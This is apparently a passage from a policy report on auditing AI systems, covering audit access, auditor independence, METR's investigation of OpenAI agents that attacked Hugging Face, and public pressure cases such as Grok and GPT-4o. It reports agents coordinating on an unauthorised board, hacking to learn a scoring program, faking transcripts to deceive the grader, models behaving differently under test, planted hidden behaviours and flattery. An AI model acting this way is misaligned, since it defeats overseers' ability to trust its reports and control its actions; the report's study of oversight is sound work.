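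It is uncertain how far any of this applies to faults that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that training a model to have one specific fault changes a small, readable part of it, so the fault may be easier to find than one that developed gradually. But Wang and colleagues found that such training can damage a model's general abilities, and that in two earlier collections of test models, one white-box tool worked better on the less damaged ones. A tool's poor result may therefore be due more to the test model than to the tool. Most of the test models were also built on small or older open models, far less capable than the leading commercial models of 2026.

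### From the audit to everyday use

Even with full access to a model, an auditor can't be sure that it will behave in use as it did in the audit. Suppose a system wrongly rejects 1 per cent of simple benefit claims and 20 per cent of complicated ones. If nine in ten of the auditor's test cases are simple, she will measure an error rate of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9 per cent. At an office where seven in ten claims are complicated, the rate will be 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 20 = 14.3 per cent. The auditor can't learn an office's mix of claims from the model's weights, so she has to get it from the operator, or at least report her results separately for each kind of claim.

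A model may also respond differently when its input looks like a test, so Cen and Alur go too far when they say that black-box results are guaranteed to match how an AI system would behave in practice. Taylor and colleagues cite evidence that advanced models can already recognise tests and behave differently in them. White-box tools may reveal that a model has recognised a test, as the Jacobian lens did in the staged blackmail scenario. The auditor then knows to distrust the result, but not what the model would do outside the test.

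### The audited model and the deployed system

The operator may also be running something different from what the auditor examined. A change of instructions alone can greatly alter a model's behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues gave some of their models a hidden behaviour by training them on documents about a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, and the models display it when their instructions identify them as PRISM-4. An auditor who examined the same weights with other instructions might miss it.

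An audit can measure how often a model makes mistakes, but the harm those mistakes cause also depends on the tools and permissions the operator chooses later. An update can also make the measurement out of date.

The operator may even be using another model. HubSpot's platform selects a model automatically, and MJ Rathbun's operator switched between several providers. A less honest operator could advertise an audited model and use a cheaper one for some customers. Little public evidence shows how often this happens, and a customer who sees only the answers would struggle to prove it.

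Outsiders who test the live service have an advantage, because they test the model together with the operator's instructions, tools and filters, which is what affected people encounter. They may not be able to say which part caused a failure, but they can show that the service failed, which an auditor can't do even after months with the weights at the developer's offices. To connect the two kinds of evidence, the operator would have to record which model version, instructions and tools it used at the time, and let an auditor check those records. It is hard to require this of a private person who runs an agent at home.

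### What would settle the question

A decisive experiment would use faults that nobody planted. Developers sometimes discover serious problems in a model only after release. They could keep the original versions and give them to investigators who hadn't heard of the problems, mixed with versions in which no serious problem had been found. The organisers would randomly assign investigators to ordinary chat, full black-box control, white-box access, or white-box access plus documents, and give them all the same time. They would count false accusations as well as discoveries, and check whether each finding also held for the live service.

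Such an experiment would need a little over 90 separate investigations at each level of access to distinguish reliably between success rates of 35 and 55 per cent. Anthropic considers it nearly impossible to recruit enough human experts for meaningful statistics, so AI agents would have to carry out most of the investigations. Some human teams would also be needed to check that the agents' results apply to people.

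If investigators with only black-box access found nearly as many real faults as investigators with weights and documents, and made no more false accusations, outsiders could do most of the checking. The law could then concentrate on protecting outsiders and giving them good black-box tools. If the black-box investigators missed many serious faults that the others found, no amount of public testing would make up for a company's refusal to open its models and records.

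## Can auditors be independent of the companies they examine?

Developers mostly decide which outsiders may examine their models and records. An auditor who needs a company's permission has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Anthropic recognises this danger. It wants its evaluators to hold no shares in the company and take no money from it, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*.

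An auditor can depend on a company for access as well as money. A company pays its financial auditor, but the law requires it to hire one. METR, the nonprofit that examined OpenAI's monitoring, takes no fee, but a developer can refuse to give it access. Some people think contracts and public promises can make evaluators independent enough. Others want the law to require audits, and preferably to let someone other than the company choose the auditor.

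### The case for voluntary audits

The White House accord of September 2026 relies on promises from its signatories, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI. NPR reports that they agreed to work with an outside assessor and promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions.

Promises can take effect quickly. OpenAI announced its agreements with four evaluators in November and, ITPro reports, linked them to the accord. By contrast, the EU took more than five years after drafting the AI Act to gain the power to inspect a model.

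Some companies had also let outsiders examine them before the accord. *Updates*, METR's list of its publications, includes a three-week exercise from early 2026 in which a METR researcher attacked Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents and found several new weaknesses. In May, METR reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with AI systems doing AI research, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version as the two had discussed (METR, 2026).

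Supporters of voluntary audits can also argue that nobody yet knows what a law should require. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems effectively. Testing agents that work together is harder still, because many more things can affect the result. A law passed now might force auditors to keep using a poor test for years.

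Companies also have good reasons to be selective about which auditors they let in. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its computers for weaknesses. It believes they got nothing sensitive. But if a law let every licensed auditor demand a developer's secrets, thieves could steal them from many more places.

The accord left unclear who would pay the evaluators, how much they would see and to whom they would report, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). A company that breaks its promise doesn't break any law.

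### The case for requiring audits

A developer that cares little about safety can decline a voluntary audit, or it can invite an evaluator and end the arrangement once the findings become embarrassing. Evaluators know this when they write their reports, and it may make them reluctant to criticize the developer.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) lists other pressures on assessors, who may depend on contracts from a single developer, hold shares in it from an earlier job, or hope to work there later. The paper cites the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees. Andersen overlooked signs of fraud, and Enron's collapse wiped out thousands of jobs and pensions.

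Andersen's audits of Enron were compulsory, but Enron could choose its auditor and decide how much consulting work to give the firm. A law that only requires companies to hire an auditor would leave this kind of pressure in place.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI said the agents did it to steal the test's solutions. The Decoder reported that METR responded by publicly calling on AI companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the companies' own investigations. OpenAI agreed to let METR examine this incident.

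METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on 26 August 2026. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR investigated with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of Redwood Research, whom METR had hired for the purpose. They spent six days at OpenAI's premises. OpenAI had planned for two days, but invited them back twice when the data proved inadequate.

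The team looked mostly at agents' activity between 7 and 13 July. Its remit excluded earlier incidents during training, a later breach of OpenAI's own systems, the company's internal investigation and its plans for preventing a repeat. The investigators couldn't question the model responsible for most of the activity because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either.

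METR took no payment, but it used OpenAI's models, at OpenAI's expense, to read the huge volume of records. It estimated that an ordinary customer would have paid about $400,000 for this. The main model it used, GPT-5.6 Sol, had played a small part in the incident. METR caught one AI analysis that didn't make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. It had no specific evidence that the analysis was misleading on purpose, but an investigation isn't fully independent if its main research tool comes from the company under investigation.

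METR added a good deal to what the public knew. According to noze's summary, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board, and 700 of them took part in the attack. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to find out how the test's scoring program worked, which differs from OpenAI's first explanation. It also found faked records in 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined. The agents seem to have faked them mostly to deceive the scoring program and only rarely to deceive people. Even so, an auditor can't assume that an agent's transcript shows what the agent did.

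OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report. METR stated that, except where it said otherwise, the removals left out nothing important to its conclusions. Readers have to take METR's word for this, but its statement is more useful to them than unexplained gaps would be.

The findings reflected badly on OpenAI. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* says the report helped create the conditions for a national panic about AI safety. Greenblatt had publicly called for an investigation before he joined it. So a developer can let in critical outsiders who then publish damaging findings. But OpenAI decided which week they could study, and nobody outside the company could force it to open its records of the other incidents.

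### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had both worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been METR's main technical contact. They say OpenAI dismissed them for their contact with outside evaluators. OpenAI says all three mishandled sensitive information and denies punishing anyone for raising concerns.

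The Wall Street Journal gives the fullest account of the earlier events. In the summer, Balesni and others at OpenAI had urged companies not to develop models whose reasoning people can't read. Greenblatt had drafted a similar proposal. Balesni says OpenAI gave him permission to discuss the subject with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing his own version. Korbak had meanwhile complained internally that METR might not get enough access. Mia Glaese, the vice president in charge of safety research, wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property.

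On 1 September the news site The Information reported that a secret technique had made Astra more powerful but its reasoning less transparent. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. According to Balesni, its investigators suspected Greenblatt. They asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had used disappearing messages to talk to him on the messaging app Signal. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three. Greenblatt denies giving The Information any confidential material.

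Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his reply that "talking to METR was my job". He says nobody told him which communication was at fault or put anything in writing. Balesni was told he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean OpenAI suspected him of leaking, which he denies doing.

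Wang says OpenAI told her the reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She had received access to the inbox for recruiting work and says she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove that access. OpenAI told the Journal that the access itself wasn't the problem.

OpenAI's account is less detailed. The company says that a thorough investigation found violations of clear policies, according to a statement reported in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It told NPR that the three had broken its rules more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, republished by KJZZ). It also says that using Signal without approval was only part of the reason for the firings. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing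 of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) notes that the company did not disclose the specific violations.

Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. Someone had apparently leaked information about Astra, and any company would investigate that. No one can check whether the messages that have disappeared contained secrets. On the other hand, OpenAI alleges a pattern of misconduct without describing it, and the researchers it dismissed had argued for giving outsiders more access. Both accounts could be partly true, if the researchers broke a rule that OpenAI would have overlooked in employees it found less troublesome.

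The dismissals may discourage other employees even if OpenAI had good reasons for them. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside organisations. Auditors depend on such conversations because staff can tell them which records to ask for. Korbak wants companies to write clear rules on what employees may tell an auditor, which would also protect companies from careless disclosures.

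The three researchers warned in a letter published on 8 October that OpenAI might use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR. But the company said the next day that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, and the agreements it announced in November include METR. ITPro reports that METR will carry out two assessments, on alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results).

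### The terms for embedded evaluators

Anthropic published the terms of its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems, roughly equal to what Anthropic's own risk assessors have. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues. This partly provides the clear rule Korbak wanted.

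Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access, each with its own rules on publication. These rules differ from some earlier terms. In August 2025, for example, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published about GPT-5.

| Arrangement | Access | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
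| METR on GPT-5, 2025 | An evaluation that included sensitive company information | OpenAI had to approve the report |
| METR on the Hugging Face attack, 2026 | Six days on site, mostly records from one week | OpenAI could remove information; METR said whether this affected its conclusions |
| Anthropic's lowest tier | A narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve the report |
| Anthropic's middle tier | More information | Anthropic can require removals, which the evaluator may dispute in public |
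| Anthropic's highest tier (METR) | Close to an employee's | As in the middle tier |

Anthropic cannot block METR's findings, and it can require METR to remove only information in narrowly defined categories. METR can object publicly to a removal as long as it doesn't reveal the withheld information. This right is valuable because a company that hides too much will have to explain itself. Reuters had reported earlier in the week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had become more open as they went on.

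METR still can't see customers' data, legally privileged documents or the architecture (internal design) of Anthropic's models. Anthropic says architectures are especially likely to leak. But an architecture may determine whether anyone can read a model's reasoning, which is what worried Balesni and his colleagues. An evaluator who can't examine the architecture may have to infer its effects from the model's behaviour.

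Anthropic compares the arrangement with the government inspectors who work inside large banks. The comparison is only partly right, because a bank can't choose its inspectors or ask them to leave, and they work for an authority that can punish the bank. METR can publish a warning, but it can't order Anthropic to do anything.

The evaluators' tasks also differ. Goodfire, one of the four organisations that signed with OpenAI, will help the company analyse and debug models during training. The work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will publish what it discovers. This may be useful, but Goodfire would be poorly placed to audit the same models afterwards, since it would be judging the results of its own advice.

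### Who pays the evaluators

Most evaluators are small nonprofits that few people outside the industry had heard of before the summer of 2026. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that "the problem, as always, is money". Developers who pay for evaluations become the evaluators' customers, but without their money, someone else has to donate the funds.

METR is funded by donations, but it refuses them from employees of leading AI companies and does not accept payment for its risk assessments. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. AVERI, Brundage's institute, also refuses cash from these companies and their executives, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

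Both organisations accept free use of the companies' models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI among those that have provided access and tokens, the units in which companies charge for using a model. An evaluator can't test a model without some of this help. But the help can be large, as with the $400,000 worth of tokens in the Hugging Face investigation, and a company can end it at any time.

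A nonprofit evaluator that relies on donations may lose its donors when public attention moves on, whereas a bank's auditor can expect her fee next year. Donors may also have strong opinions about how dangerous AI is, and a critic could suspect the evaluator of looking for findings that please its donors. The best answer to this suspicion is probably to publish the methods and data, as far as confidentiality allows.

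Judging by the sum METR raised, money may be less scarce than people assume. Brundage and colleagues estimated that a continuous audit would cost several million dollars a year. At an assumed $5 million each, audits of all six companies that signed the accord would cost $30 million a year. Finding enough people who can do the work and have no ties to the companies may be harder.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

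New York City's Local Law 144 has required yearly bias audits of hiring tools since July 2023, but hardly anyone enforces it. The audits cover race and gender, and employers must publish a summary of the results and notify job applicants. The auditor must not have helped to develop or use the software and must have no financial interest in the employer or the vendor, but the employer still chooses and pays the auditor.

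In a study published in 2024, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5 per cent, and notices to applicants from 13.

Wright and colleagues couldn't say how many of the employers without an audit on their websites had broken the law. The law covers only software that replaces or substantially assists human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own software fits this description. An employer that posts no audit may use no such software, may have convinced itself that its software falls outside the definition, or may be ignoring the law. The researchers call this situation "null compliance".

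Auditors calculate an impact ratio by dividing one group's selection rate by that of the group selected most often. If a tool picks 30 per cent of men and 24 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, and nearly all the ratios in the audits that employers did publish were above that level. The software may have been fair, but employers with worse results also had an obvious reason to decide that the law didn't apply to them.

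In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, an elected official who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement. The department in charge relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, and three quarters of them didn't reach the right department. City officials had looked at 32 companies and found one that seemed to be breaking the law. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same 32 and found at least 17 possible violations.

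Small fines don't explain this failure. The first violation costs up to $500 and later ones up to $1,500, and each day counts separately, so a year of violations could cost more than half a million dollars. But an employer who expects that nobody will check can ignore a fine of any size. The irresponsible operator in the earlier example took care only if the chance of detection and proof was above one in three, but city officials had noticed only about one in seventeen possible violations.

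### Laws on advanced AI and on employees who speak out

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most advanced AI models to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, which instead requires large developers to publish their plans for dealing with catastrophic risks. They must also disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators to assess those risks, but a developer that used none can comply by saying so. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

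An Illinois bill introduced in 2025, HB 3506, would have gone further by requiring developers to hire a reputable outside auditor at least once a year. The developer would still have picked the auditor, as employers do in New York City.

In September 2025, senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill to avoid this by making the government the examiner. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy, and would pay at least $1 million a day for releasing a system without doing so. Companies would no longer control who examines them, but the department would need experts whom the AI companies also want to hire. The officials in charge would also answer to a president who, as CNBC notes, has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing".

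A court case can also force a company to open its records. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". If the case goes ahead, the state may be able to demand internal documents that OpenAI never showed METR. But it would get them long after the incidents, and much of the evidence may remain confidential.

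Whatever the audit arrangements, employees are likely to know about some problems before any auditor does. In a 2024 open letter, current and former OpenAI employees complained that the industry had too little oversight and that staff who spoke out lacked protection. CNBC's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry* quotes their warning that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight".

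SB 53 now protects some of these people. Employees who assess or manage the most serious safety risks may report a substantial danger of catastrophe, or a violation of the law, to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, and the developer may not punish them for it. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also let staff report dangers anonymously within the company.

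This protection would fit the OpenAI dispute poorly. The authorities in SB 53 don't include private evaluators such as METR, so an employee who tells one too much may have no protection under the law, even if the company invited the evaluator in. Legislators could extend the protection to safety-relevant information shared with approved auditors. The auditors would then need a duty to keep trade secrets, with penalties for disclosing them.

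METR has proposed less ambitious measures for companies to adopt themselves. The day before Anthropic published its terms, METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly and be open about any limits on access. A private interview lets an employee speak without a manager in the room, but the company may still find out that she spoke if it later searches her phone.

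### Pooled fees and an auditor of auditors

Developers could pay for audits through a common fund, with each contributing perhaps in proportion to its revenue. An independent body would assign the auditors and pay them a fixed fee, so an auditor who wrote a harsh report wouldn't lose a customer. Brundage has mentioned pooled industry funding as one possibility, according to MINT Research.

Industries have shared inspectors before. Koivula and Tlaie describe how, after a boiler explosion killed one person at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. That association was the beginning of the TÜV organisations, which now inspect everything from cars to medical devices. The owners had a common interest in safe boilers, but competing AI developers may find it harder to agree on what an inspector should see.

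The best evidence for such a system comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The law there required many factories to have their pollution audited, and each factory chose and paid its auditor. In 2013, Esther Duflo and three other economists reported a two-year experiment with 473 factories. For about half, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

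Under the old system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. Under the new one, they were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely pass a factory, and the factories reduced their pollution. How auditors are chosen and paid can therefore change both what they report and what companies do.

The economists changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The repeat measurements may have mattered as much as the central fund, but they would be harder to arrange in AI. An inspector's smoke reading can be checked by having a second inspector measure the same chimney, whereas competent teams may examine the same model and disagree about whether it is hiding something.

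Someone would still have to check the auditors. After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the accounting firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. It can fine firms or ban them from auditing these companies, and most of its money comes from mandatory fees on listed companies. Its inspectors found serious deficiencies in 39 per cent of the audits they reviewed in 2024. They concentrate on risky audits, and a deficiency means that the auditor had too little evidence for her opinion, not that the accounts were wrong. Still, this is a poor record for a profession with detailed standards and more than a century of experience.

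A similar board for AI could select a few audits each year, examine the evidence behind them and repeat some of the tests. It would need the same secret material as the original auditors, so developers would have to trust one more organisation with it. It would also have to find inspectors with no ties to those auditors. That would be difficult in a field this small, where many of the people qualified to review an audit will have worked with those who wrote it. METR, for example, hired Greenblatt after he had worked with it on the Hugging Face investigation.

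## Does public exposure change what operators do?

Users, volunteers and journalists, like METR, cannot give a company orders, so community oversight depends heavily on how operators react when people find out about a fault. Some people think publicity gets companies to act faster than the law does. A company can change a chatbot's instructions in an afternoon, while a regulator has to collect evidence, hear the company's defence and wait for appeals. Others reply that publicity works only on companies with a reputation to lose, and that the improvements fade once the public loses interest.

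### The companies named in Gender Shades

The best early measurement comes from face-analysis software. In the Gender Shades study of February 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++), that guess from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman. The usual test photographs showed mostly lighter-skinned men, so Buolamwini and Gebru assembled pictures of members of parliament with a much more even mix of sexes and skin tones. The products made very few mistakes about lighter-skinned men and many about darker-skinned women.

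Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing*. They also tested products from Amazon and a smaller company, Kairos, neither of which the first study had named.

| Company | All faces, May 2017 | All faces, August 2018 | Darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.2% wrong | 0.5% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
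| Megvii | 9.9% | 1.6% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon (not named) | no test | 8.7% | no test | 31.4% |
| Kairos (not named) | no test | 6.6% | no test | 22.5% |

All three named companies had improved most on the group they had served worst. The two unnamed companies were about as bad at recognising darker-skinned women as the named companies had been a year earlier, though neither made any mistakes with lighter-skinned men.

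This doesn't prove that the publicity caused the improvement. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving just as fast from a worse start. The researchers also named only three companies and hadn't picked them at random. If each had an even chance of improving that much anyway, all three would have done so one time in eight. But Microsoft and IBM both mentioned Gender Shades when they announced their new versions.

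Even if the study caused the changes, publicity may not have been the reason. The researchers sent the companies their results privately on 19 December 2017, seven weeks before the companies were publicly named. IBM released a new version 66 days after the results were sent, and Microsoft and Megvii took just over six months. Some of their engineers may have been glad to learn of a fault they could fix. But the companies also knew that the results would soon be public, and each could expect its rivals to advertise any improvement.

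Amazon later provided a rough second test of public exposure. After Raji and Buolamwini named it, the company disputed their results but also updated its product. *Saving Face* (2020) then tested several kinds of face analysis on photographs of celebrities. For both Amazon and Microsoft, the differences between groups were smallest in guessing gender, the task on which outsiders had publicly tested them. Companies may therefore fix only what the last audit measured. In 2019 the US standards agency, NIST, tested 189 algorithms, many of which decide whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones.

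The longer-term record is mixed. During the American protests against racism in June 2020, IBM said it would leave the general face-recognition business, and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales of the technology to US police forces. In 2022, Microsoft announced that it would withdraw the feature that guesses gender. In 2023, however, journalists found that IBM had agreed to build a biometric system with face matching for the British government. IBM replied that it still didn't sell general-purpose face recognition or support mass surveillance.

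### Grok's instructions and the posts about Hitler

Grok is a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI develops and runs on X, his social network. On 14 May 2025 it began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball or television. Its answers on X are public, so users noticed within hours, and the replies about South Africa stopped the same day.

The next day xAI said that someone had made an unauthorized change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model. It promised to publish the prompts, to stop employees from changing them without a review, and to have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock. No regulator seems to have played a part. The company had blamed an employee for a similar change in February, when users discovered an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.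 That embarrassment evidently hadn't led xAI to adopt a control strong enough to prevent the change in May.

The new controls didn't prevent a worse incident on 8 July, when Grok praised Hitler in posts on X and called itself "MechaHitler". Users and Jewish organisations protested, and by the evening xAI was deleting posts and had stopped Grok from replying in text. Because xAI was now publishing Grok's prompts, anyone could see that it had recently told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and that it then removed the line.

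A few days later, however, xAI mostly blamed outdated instructions that separate software had been adding for 16 hours. Outsiders could not check this explanation as they could the published file. If it is right, the file contained only part of Grok's instructions.

A Turkish court blocked some of the posts, and a Polish minister said he would complain to the European Commission. But the following week the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, so at least one large customer wasn't deterred. The repair also didn't last very well. In November 2025 Grok repeated a Holocaust denier's claim about the Auschwitz gas chambers to French users, and prosecutors in Paris added the post to an existing investigation of X.

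### Sexualised images of real people

The third episode was much more harmful, and xAI took longer to respond. Shortly before Christmas 2025, Grok gained a button for editing any picture on X, according to an AFP report in Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni, după scandalul „deepfake”-urilor generate de Grok*. Some users had Grok undress women and children in photographs without their consent. According to one analysis cited in *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, Grok produced up to 6,700 sexualised images an hour at the peak.

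The women in the pictures were among the first to complain. AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, soon studied images from 50,000 posts mentioning Grok between 25 December and 1 January. According to the nonprofit's researcher in Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*, 53 per cent of the images showed people in "minimal attire". Most of those people appeared to be women, and another AI model classified 2 per cent as 18 or younger.

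X first limited image editing to paying users. On 14 January, about three weeks after the button appeared, it announced a block on edits that put real people in revealing clothing. Euronews' *X bans sexually explicit Grok deepfakes* (2026) reported that the block also applied to paying users.

By then regulators had become involved. Ofcom, the British regulator for online safety, contacted X on 5 January, gave it four days to answer, and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). In the worst cases it can ask a court to make advertisers and payment firms withdraw, or to have the site blocked. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok for a time. The European Commission ordered X to keep its documents about Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator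 investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*. The Commission opened its own investigation later in January.

The block often failed. In tests described in Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters asked Grok for sexualised pictures, often telling it that the person was vulnerable or hadn't consented. According to Malwarebytes, a security software company, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82 per cent) and, five days later, with 29 of 43 (67 per cent), a fall small enough to be chance. Chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same requests, so a better filter was feasible. According to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*, a reporter for The Verge found that Grok would still undress pictures of him.

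Most of these failures happened outside public view. X had announced limits on what Grok posted publicly, but Android Headlines' *Grok AI produces sexualized images in recent tests despite new restrictions* reports that the private chat could still produce the images. A company that responds mainly to embarrassment has more reason to restrict public posts than private chats, even though an abuser can copy a picture from a chat and send it to anyone.

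Regulators kept working on the case after most newspapers had moved on. In an October 2026 update, Ofcom said that xAI, by then called SpaceXAI, had stopped people in Britain from using the separate Grok app to make or view pornographic images. During its investigation, Ofcom had also found that some accounts could see pornography on X without proving their age, and X then fixed this. But after nine months, Ofcom had not reached even a provisional decision on whether X broke the law. It couldn't investigate how people made images in the separate app, because the Online Safety Act only partly covers chatbots.

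The European Commission's investigation was also still open in early December. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) points out that large platforms must assess their own risks under EU law, and that X's three annual reports never mentioned Grok. It cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. The Commission fined X €120 million over transparency in December 2025, just before the scandal, according to European Newsroom's *Nudification blocks the EU's struggle for more safety online*. The fine was for other failings, but it evidently didn't make X much more cautious.

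The scandal also led to a new EU law, which since 2 December 2026 has banned AI systems made for creating sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps*, the ban also covers systems sold without reasonable precautions against such use, and operators who use a system for this purpose. The law came less than a year after the first complaints, which is fast for the EU. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new law more than it needed to enforce its existing ones.

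### OpenAI's flattering chatbot and Clearview's face search

OpenAI's quickest reversal followed its 25 April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model most people then used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with nearly everything they said. In one widely shared exchange, it congratulated someone who claimed to have stopped taking their medication. Users posted so many examples over the weekend that OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the old version on Monday, three days after the release.

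OpenAI then published an unusually frank explanation. Some of its testers had felt something was slightly off, but the company had gone ahead with the release because its measurements looked good and people in a trial liked the new version. It had no test for flattery. It thought training the model on users' thumbs-up ratings had contributed to the problem, and promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to delay a release.

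The withdrawn version never came back, but the public pressure that gets a company to fix what users dislike may also lead it to keep something harmful that they enjoy. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and many users protested because they missed the older model's warmth. Within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. It did not remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT until February 2026. By then several families had sued, claiming that the model had encouraged relatives to kill themselves, which OpenAI disputes.

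Clearview AI, an American company, has survived far more hostile publicity. It copies photographs of faces from websites without asking and lets police search them to identify people. The New York Times exposed it in January 2020, when it had about 3 billion pictures. The company claimed more than 30 billion in 2023, and *60 miliard tváří*, an article on the Czech technology site Lupa.cz, gives a figure of over 60 billion by May 2025.

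Between 2022 and 2024, the data protection authorities of Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined Clearview about €96 million in total. In October 2025, the Austrian privacy group noyb complained that the company had ignored the authorities, and asked Austrian prosecutors to take up the matter. According to Lupa.cz, Clearview has not appointed the EU representative that European law requires, which makes it harder for officials to enforce anything against the company.

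Britain fined Clearview £7.5 million in 2022 and ordered it to delete British residents' data. One tribunal overturned the decision in 2023, a higher one reversed that ruling in 2025, and the Court of Appeal heard the case in October 2026. Clearview argues that British law doesn't cover it, partly because its clients are foreign law-enforcement and security bodies. The campaign group Privacy International replied that serving foreign police doesn't exempt Clearview (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*).

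Publicity has done so little because of who those clients are. Clearview's lawyer told the court that 190 of the company's 236 clients were police, federal investigative or military bodies and the rest also worked in law enforcement or national security, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*. They want to identify suspects, and a bigger database helps them do it. Some police forces may even have learned from the Times article that they could buy the product. US immigration enforcement was still spending money on Clearview in 2026, according to Cushing and Masnick of the website Techdirt.

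Clearview's early users included shops and banks, but in 2022 it agreed not to sell its database to most private businesses in the United States, settling a lawsuit under an Illinois privacy law. That law gave people a claim that an American court could enforce, which the European authorities did not have. A second American settlement would have given people whose pictures Clearview had collected a share in the company. *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift* (Wood, 2026) reports that an appeals court threw out that settlement in July 2026 and called its benefits "meager".

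### When pressure works

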